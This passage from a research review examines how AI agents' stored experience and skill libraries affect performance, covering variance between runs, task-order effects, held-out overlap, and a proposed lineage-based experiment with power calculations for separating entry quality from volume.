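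In the puzzle experiments, too, allowing GPT-5.4 to delete entries as well as add them raised final success in all four comparisons, by 4 to 14 points. Here the model decided what to delete, so the benefit of deletion doesn't depend on one particular rule.

Deleting skills that haven't been used recently is safer for Tam and colleagues' agent than it would be for most others, because its library starts empty for each problem and is used only for that problem. A skill that the agent ignores five times in a row has probably stopped being relevant. In a mixed stream of tasks, a skill for a job that makes up one task in twenty has a 77% chance of going unused for the next five tasks, so the rule would usually delete it before it was needed again, even if it was the only entry for that job.

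Recent use is also a poor guide to whether an entry is out of date. In the earlier experiment with a renamed calendar field, the agent kept copying the old name because scheduling events was a common task. Pruning by use would keep that entry for the same reason. Removing it requires checking the result or noticing that the program has changed.

### Differences between runs

Most results for web agents come from a single run. Ye and colleagues therefore ran Agent Workflow Memory and ReasoningBank three times each on three web-browsing benchmarks, with GPT-5-mini as the base model. They told the distilling model whether each attempt had really succeeded, so errors by a language-model judge can't explain the results.

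Stored experience usually made results vary more between runs. Across the benchmarks' 12 groups of tasks and the two methods, the standard deviation of the success rate was higher with memory than without it in 17 of 24 comparisons, lower in five and the same in two. On the map tasks, the gap between the best and worst runs grew from 2.8 points without memory to 8.3 with ReasoningBank.

The evidence for greater variation is much stronger for ReasoningBank than for Agent Workflow Memory. A standard deviation from three runs is a very rough estimate, so the overall pattern matters more than any one comparison. ReasoningBank's standard deviation rose in 10 of the 12 groups, which would be unlikely to happen by chance. Agent Workflow Memory's rose in 7 and fell in 3, which could easily happen by chance.

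The map tasks suggest how two runs of the same agent come to differ. When the map website was slow to load, the agent sometimes estimated a distance with the Haversine formula, which gives the shortest distance between two points on a sphere. This isn't the distance by road, but the estimate was occasionally close enough to count as correct, and the method entered the store as a useful strategy. The earlier it appeared in a run, the more often the agent retrieved it afterwards, so one slow page load could affect dozens of later tasks.

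ReasoningBank's average gain across WebArena was 1.5 points, from 54.8% to 56.3%, but the difference wasn't statistically significant (p = 0.23). Agent Workflow Memory did 0.7 points worse than no memory. One reason may be that the base agent had improved, since a stronger agent already knows much of what the stored lessons contain. Without any memory, the improved agent succeeded on 55.3% of the 684 tasks that Ouyang and colleagues had used, compared with 53.9% for their best base model with ReasoningBank.

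However, three runs are far too few to rule out a small benefit. On WebArena's GitLab tasks, with the variation Ye and colleagues observed, an 80% chance of detecting a true gain of 1.5 points would require about 50 runs of each version. The same chance of detecting a 5-point gain would require about five runs of each.

### Task order

Researchers usually give WebArena's tasks to an agent in numerical order, and the early tasks tend to be easier. In two of the three sequences that Ye and colleagues plotted, the agent without memory succeeded on about 75% of tasks at the start and on fewer than 40% after the 150th. When they shuffled the tasks, ReasoningBank's gain of 1.5 points over the agent without memory became an average loss of 4.5 points. In one shuffled order, Agent Workflow Memory scored 49.1% and ReasoningBank scored 49.8%, while the agent without memory scored 54.8%.

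A store may do better if its first lessons are sound. In the default order, the first lessons come mostly from tasks the agent can solve, and they are in place before the difficult tasks begin. In a shuffled order, more of the first lessons come from failures, which the model may misinterpret. Ye and colleagues didn't test this explanation, and they tried only two shuffled orders. On a second benchmark, VisualWebArena, ReasoningBank was less sensitive to the order.

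They did find many lessons that misunderstood the task or the agent's situation. In one task, a user of a shopping site mentioned jaw clenching and asked to see something that could help. The agent should have found a suitable product, but it advised seeing a dentist or doctor. The model then produced a lesson from this failure about gathering details from a patient before giving medical guidance. Other lessons advised asking the user for confirmation, which was impossible in the test environment and could leave the agent waiting until its time ran out.

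To prevent such lessons, Ye and colleagues gave the distilling model the scoring rules for each task, reports of failed clicks and other failed actions, and clearer instructions about what the agent could do. Together these changes raised ReasoningBank's success rate by 2.9 points in one shuffled order and 1.1 in the other. They calculate that this recovered 31% of the drop, but in both orders the agent still did worse than one with no memory. Most deployed agents also wouldn't have the scoring rules.

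Ordering tasks from easy to hard can make an agent's stored experience appear to be improving when it is no more effective than before. For example, if the store always corrects a fifth of the errors the agent would otherwise make, it will correct more errors on harder tasks simply because the agent would make more of them.

| Part of the sequence | Success without the store | Success with the store | Gain |
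|---|---|---|---|
| Early, easy tasks | 75% | 80% | 5 points |
| Late, hard tasks | 40% | 52% | 12 points |

The gain more than doubles because hard tasks leave more errors to correct, even though the store is no more effective than before. On a chart, the two success rates would move apart, which readers could easily mistake for accumulating skill.

The entries can also look more mature for the same reason. An easy task may only require finding the right link, so the agent records a lesson about links, while a harder task may require comparing several pages against a list of conditions and lead to a lesson about cross-checking. This could explain Ouyang and colleagues' example of a strategy that progresses from navigation to cross-referencing. Giving the hard tasks first to an agent with an empty memory would show whether it writes the sophisticated lessons straight away.

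An agent's success rate alone is misleading when later tasks are easier. In Zeng and colleagues' experiments on a benchmark called DDXPlus, Hippocam diagnosed 87.3% of the first 150 patients correctly and 98.7% of the next 150. Two very different memory systems improved by similar amounts, from 84.0% to 98.7% and from 86.0% to 97.3%. All three may have learned the list of possible diagnoses from the correct answers they saw after each case, or the second group of patients may have been easier to diagnose. The agent without memory diagnosed only the first 150, so its results can't show whether the second group was easier.

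## An experiment that separates quality from volume

The experiment proposed here combines methods from several of the studies above and takes its scale from the DxEvolve study by Ren and colleagues.

### Five stores

An agent works through 2,000 source tasks, consulting its earlier entries during each one. It writes one entry after each task. Researchers then hold fixed the base model, the retriever, the instructions and the amount of stored text the agent may read. They test the agent with each of five stores on the same 400 held-out tasks. The stores are read-only during testing, so nothing from a held-out task can become an entry. The success rates here are invented.

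| Store | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 60% |
| First 300 entries | 68% |
| Last 300 entries | 71% |
| Random 300 entries | 70% |
| All 2,000 entries | 75% |

The quality effect is the late store's score minus the early store's, 71 − 68 = 3 points. The volume effect is the full store's score minus the random store's, 75 − 70 = 5 points. A random set of 300 entries has the same average quality as the full store, apart from chance differences, so the two stores differ mainly in size. Drawing several random sets reduces those chance differences. Comparing the full store with the first 300 entries would give 75 − 68 = 7 points, which mixes the two effects.

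Stores with equal numbers of entries can contain different amounts of text. In *Beyond Endpoint Performance*, Lin, Liu and colleagues (2026) followed agents that learned to trade in simulated markets. The agents' skill documents grew longer under all five skill-writing methods, but only some of the agents kept improving. If late entries are longer than early ones, a fixed limit on the number of tokens the agent reads keeps researchers from mistaking the effect of extra text for better quality.

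The gain over no store, 8 to 15 points in the example, needs its own control because any added text may change how an agent works. In *Does a Self-Learning Migration Agent Learn?*, Grynets, Babenko and colleagues (2026) count a gain as learning only if the agent also does better than it does with random, shuffled or unrelated memory. A simple version of this control gives the agent entries the retriever chose for a different task.

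### Held-out tasks that are really new

A held-out task can differ from every source task and still have the same answer as one of them. Grynets and colleagues found this when they audited their own agent, which converts Oracle database code to PostgreSQL. Memory seemed to raise the agent's agreement with reference answers by 0.015 on a scale from 0 to 1, but 72% of the held-out items shared their reference answer with an item the agent had learned from. On the 103 items without this overlap, the gain was 0.002, with an interval from −0.008 to 0.011. A program that copied the answer of the most similar item the agent had learned from scored 0.222, while no version of the agent scored above 0.163.

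This kind of overlap could also make stored experience falsely appear to improve in quality if late source tasks happened to share more answers with the held-out tasks than early ones did. Researchers can prevent this by putting all tasks with the same answer or template on the same side of the split. The copying program is also an easy baseline to include.

The environment has to stay the same during the experiment, or late entries may do better only because they are newer. Xu and colleagues found that out-of-date experience lowered success whether the agent kept it as a conversation, a file of notes, retrieved entries or a saved program. If a website changes after the thousandth task, the first 300 entries describe the old site and the last 300 describe the current one, so the later entries would lead to more success even if the agent had not become better at writing them.

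### How many lineages a 3-point difference needs

Suppose the early and late stores lead to different results on 80 of the 400 held-out tasks. That is 20%, about the rate at which Renor's coding agent changed its results between two identical runs. A 3-point advantage then means that the agent solves 46 of those tasks only with the late store and 34 only with the early one. The standard error of the difference is about

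$$\frac{\sqrt{80}}{400} \approx 2.2 \text{ points}.$$

The 95% interval runs from −1.4 to 7.4 points, and McNemar's test gives a p-value of about 0.22. A single lineage therefore can't establish a 3-point quality effect.

The error is larger if the held-out tasks resemble each other. With groups of $m$ similar tasks whose results have a correlation of $\rho$, the variance grows by a factor of $1+(m-1)\rho$. For 100 groups of four tasks and a correlation of 0.5, the factor is 2.5, so the 400 tasks are only as informative as 160 unrelated ones. Grynets and colleagues encountered this problem in their own data. When they regrouped the data by reference answer and reran the agent, 88% of the apparent gain came from a single answer shared by 42 test items.

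Lineages also differ from each other, because an early accident can shape everything an agent writes afterwards. Let $\sigma$ be the standard deviation of the true late-minus-early difference across lineages. If researchers build $k$ lineages and test each store once on the same 400 tasks, the standard error of the average difference is

$$\sqrt{\frac{\sigma^2 + 2.2^2}{k}}.$$

The next table shows how many lineages give an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 3 points at the usual 5% threshold.

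| Variation between lineages ($\sigma$) | Lineages needed |
|---|---|
| 1 point | 8 |
| 2 points | 10 |
| 3 points | 15 |
| 4 points | 21 |

With $\sigma$ at 3 points, detecting the 5-point volume effect would take only seven lineages. Running each held-out task many times reduces the measurement error of 2.2 but not $\sigma$, so detecting the quality effect would take at least ten lineages even if every store were measured perfectly.

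The value of $\sigma$ is unknown. In the repeated runs by Ye and colleagues, ReasoningBank's success rate had a standard deviation between 1.2 and 4.3 points, depending on the group of tasks. Those figures are only a rough guide, because they describe single scores rather than differences between two stores, and they include testing noise. Some agents vary far more. In *AgentStream*, Yan, Liang and colleagues (2026) ran several memory methods three times on the same tasks in different orders. On 50 telecom customer-service tasks, GPT-5.4 with a method called A-Mem averaged 50%, with a standard deviation of 36 points. If task outcomes were independent, chance alone would produce a standard deviation of only about 7 points. If late-minus-early differences had a standard deviation of 36 points, detecting an average difference of 3 points would take more than 1,000 lineages.

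An average can also hide a few very bad lineages, which plotting the difference for every lineage would reveal. In one of Lin and colleagues' tests, agents learned one kind of trading task and then three unrelated kinds. The score on the original kind fell in 20.8% of cases with the skill-editing method SkillOpt and in 23.6% of cases for an agent that stored nothing, so much of this apparent forgetting was noise. But SkillOpt's average loss was larger, at 1.45 against 0.93, because its worst losses were severe.

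Fifteen lineages require 30,000 attempts at source tasks and 24,000 at held-out tasks, plus the runs without a store. A smaller version could use lineages of 400 tasks, which cuts the source attempts to 6,000, and compare the first 60 entries with the last 60. If entries improve mostly while the store is small, as the feedback model predicts, the shorter lineages would still show much of the effect.

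### The same case, early and late

The main weakness of the five-store comparison is that early and late entries come from different cases. Matching the early and late stores by task type removes part of this problem. For DxEvolve, both stores could contain the same number of entries for each of the four conditions. Researchers should report entries from successes and failures separately rather than match the stores by outcome, because a fall in failures is part of what the experiment should measure.

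Matching can balance only the differences that researchers know about, but running lineages in pairs with opposite case orders balances the others too. Lineage A takes the cases from 1 to 2,000, and lineage B takes them from 2,000 to 1. Case 100 is then the 100th case in lineage A and the 1,901st in lineage B, so the agent writes two entries from it, one with little experience and one with a lot. The same holds for every case near either end. The next table adds lineage B's scores to the invented example.

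| | Entries from cases 1–300 | Entries from cases 1,701–2,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Early in the lineage | 68% (A) | 70% (B) |
| Late in the lineage | 69% (B) | 71% (A) |

Late entries are 1 point better than early entries from the same cases. The average of the late-minus-early differences, +3 in lineage A and −1 in the other lineage, is also 1 point. Using lineage A alone would overstate the quality effect by 2 points, because cases 1,701–2,000 lead to better entries whenever the agent meets them.

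This calculation assumes that experience adds the same amount whichever cases come first, which may be false if one order runs from easy to hard. Each pair should therefore use a new random order and its reverse. Analyzing the results by pair leaves fewer independent results, so with $\sigma$ at 3 points, detecting a 3-point effect would take nine pairs, or 18 lineages.

The two entries from one case also make expert ratings more informative. Reviewers can read them side by side, in random order and with the lineage hidden, and choose the better one. The difficulty of the case doesn't affect the comparison because it is the same for both entries. If reviewers preferred the late entry 60% of the time, about 200 pairs would give an 80% chance of detecting the preference.

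Researchers can measure the effect on results by placing each entry directly in the agent's context for the ten held-out tasks most similar to its source case. Ten tasks are too few to compare one pair of entries reliably, but the average over a few hundred pairs is informative. This method bypasses the retriever, which might pass over a better entry because its description is more general. Researchers can then run the same tasks with the retriever on to see whether the agent would find the better entry by itself.

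An additional control lineage can test whether access to the store improves later entries. Neither the agent nor the distilling model in this lineage can read earlier entries. If access helps, the late entries of an ordinary lineage should be better than the control's entries from the same cases.

### What to record, and when

For every entry, the log should contain:

- the source case, its type, its place in the sequence and whether the agent solved it;
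- which older entries the agent and the distilling model had in their context at the time;
- the full text of every version, with the date and reason for each revision;
- every retrieval, with the task, the entry's rank and the number of tokens;
- any evidence that the agent materially used the entry, such as a program call or a different result without it.

DxEvolve already stores each entry's place in the sequence, its diagnosis category and the source outcome. *Remembering Is Not Enough* (2026), a study of memory in teams of agents, adds a useful measure of an entry's age at retrieval, the fraction of the task sequence that has passed since the entry was created. It also records whether each entry is still eligible for retrieval. By the end of its runs, between 11% and 67% of the entries were no longer eligible, depending on the setting. In a system like that, "all entries" could mean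 everything the agent ever wrote or only what it can still retrieve. Researchers should test both, because comparing them shows the effect of pruning.

Snapshots should be closer together at the start, when entries may be changing fastest. A reasonable schedule is to save a read-only copy of the store after 0, 30, 100, 300, 1,000 and 2,000 tasks and test each copy on the held-out tasks, much as Singh and colleagues did with their game-playing agents. An agent without a store should repeat the held-out tasks alongside each snapshot, because a change in the testing software could otherwise be mistaken for a change in the entries.

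If the system revises its entries, researchers can also use the snapshots to replace an entry's current version with its first version. *EASE* (2026), which trains a model to maintain an agent's skills, reports a similar comparison on ALFWorld. Revised skills beat their earlier versions by 3.0 points with EASE and by 1.5 points with SkillOS. This is direct evidence about revision, but a single lineage isn't enough to establish differences this small.

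### Reading the results

| Result | Likely reading |
|---|---|
| Late entries win in both orders and in same-case pairs | The agent writes better entries as experience accumulates |
| The late store wins in one order and loses by as much in the other | The cases differ, and experience has no effect on quality |
| Early and late entries are equal, but both beat entries from the lineage that couldn't read its store | Entries improved within the first 300 tasks |
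| Early and late entries are equal, and all 2,000 beat a random 300 | The store gains from volume alone |
| A random 300 beats all 2,000 | Extra entries crowd out better ones |
| Late entries get higher ratings but don't change results | The writing improved, or the agent didn't need the advice |
| Late entries help more when placed in context directly, but not through the retriever | The advice improved, but the search doesn't find it |
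| The agent uses late entries more, with no rise in net correction | The extra use is redundant, or it causes as many errors as it corrects |
| Late entries win only on tasks where the environment changed | They are more up to date |

A statistically non-significant difference is not enough to count as "equal" here. With 15 lineages and $\sigma$ at 3 points, the 95% interval extends about 2.1 points on either side of the average, so an observed difference of zero would rule out a 3-point advantage for late entries but not a 1-point advantage. With three lineages, the interval would extend more than 9 points on either side, and a difference of zero would be compatible with almost any of the readings in the table.

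Several of these patterns can occur together. For example, entries might improve over the first 300 tasks and then add only volume. The snapshots would help identify this, because the first 30 entries would do worse than 30 entries from any later part of the lineage.

### The closest published experiments

Several studies from 2026 have carried out parts of this design, but none appears to have swapped early and late stores of equal size or compared two entries that an agent wrote from the same case at different stages.

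In *From Reflection to Co-Evolution*, Yin, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ask whether an agent can improve more than the growth of its store would explain. Their system, Anchor, tests each new entry by replaying the decision it came from, with and without the entry in context. Anchor stores the entry only if including it noticeably shifts the agent's preferences towards an action that worked or away from one that failed. After 200 source tasks in ALFWorld, Anchor had kept 41% fewer entries than a version that stored everything. With Qwen3.5-27B as the base model, the agent succeeded on 96.3% of held-out tasks with Anchor's store, 73.4% with the unfiltered one and 61.2% with none.

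A 23-point advantage for the smaller store can't come from volume, so it is strong evidence that the quality of entries matters. Most of the advantage came from checking the direction of the shift, since a filter that checked only its size reached 74.9%. A fixed filter can raise quality from the first task, so the result isn't evidence that entries improve with experience. Each version of the agent also built its own store, so good early entries may have led to better later ones. Testing the early and late halves of Anchor's store separately would help to show whether that happened.

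Lin and colleagues come closest to running the reversed-order test. They gave agents the same five learning episodes in the original order, in reverse and in a mixed order, and the ranking of the methods changed. They also froze the store after every episode and tested it on held-out episodes, with and without access to what the agent had learned. But five episodes are too few to fill separate early and late stores, and they compared methods rather than entries from the same episode.

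*The Past Is Prologue* (2026) had agents build stores from the same tasks in five shuffled orders, then froze each final store and tested it on the same programming tasks. Results depended on the order and varied less when a controller rejected some of the updates. *EASE* ran 120 household tasks in six orders, starting each time with an empty store, but reports only the success rate over each whole sequence. Either experiment could supply the missing comparison if the researchers kept their logs, because a task that came early in one order will often have come late in another.

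Systems with a fixed limit on entries offer another shortcut. In *Beyond Outcome Feedback* (2026), an agent's store for ALFWorld grew from 45 entries in the first training epoch to its limit of 300 in the seventh, after which new entries replaced the lowest-scoring old ones. Frozen copies from the seventh and tenth epochs would be the same size, so comparing them on held-out tasks would test whether replacement improves a store that has stopped growing.
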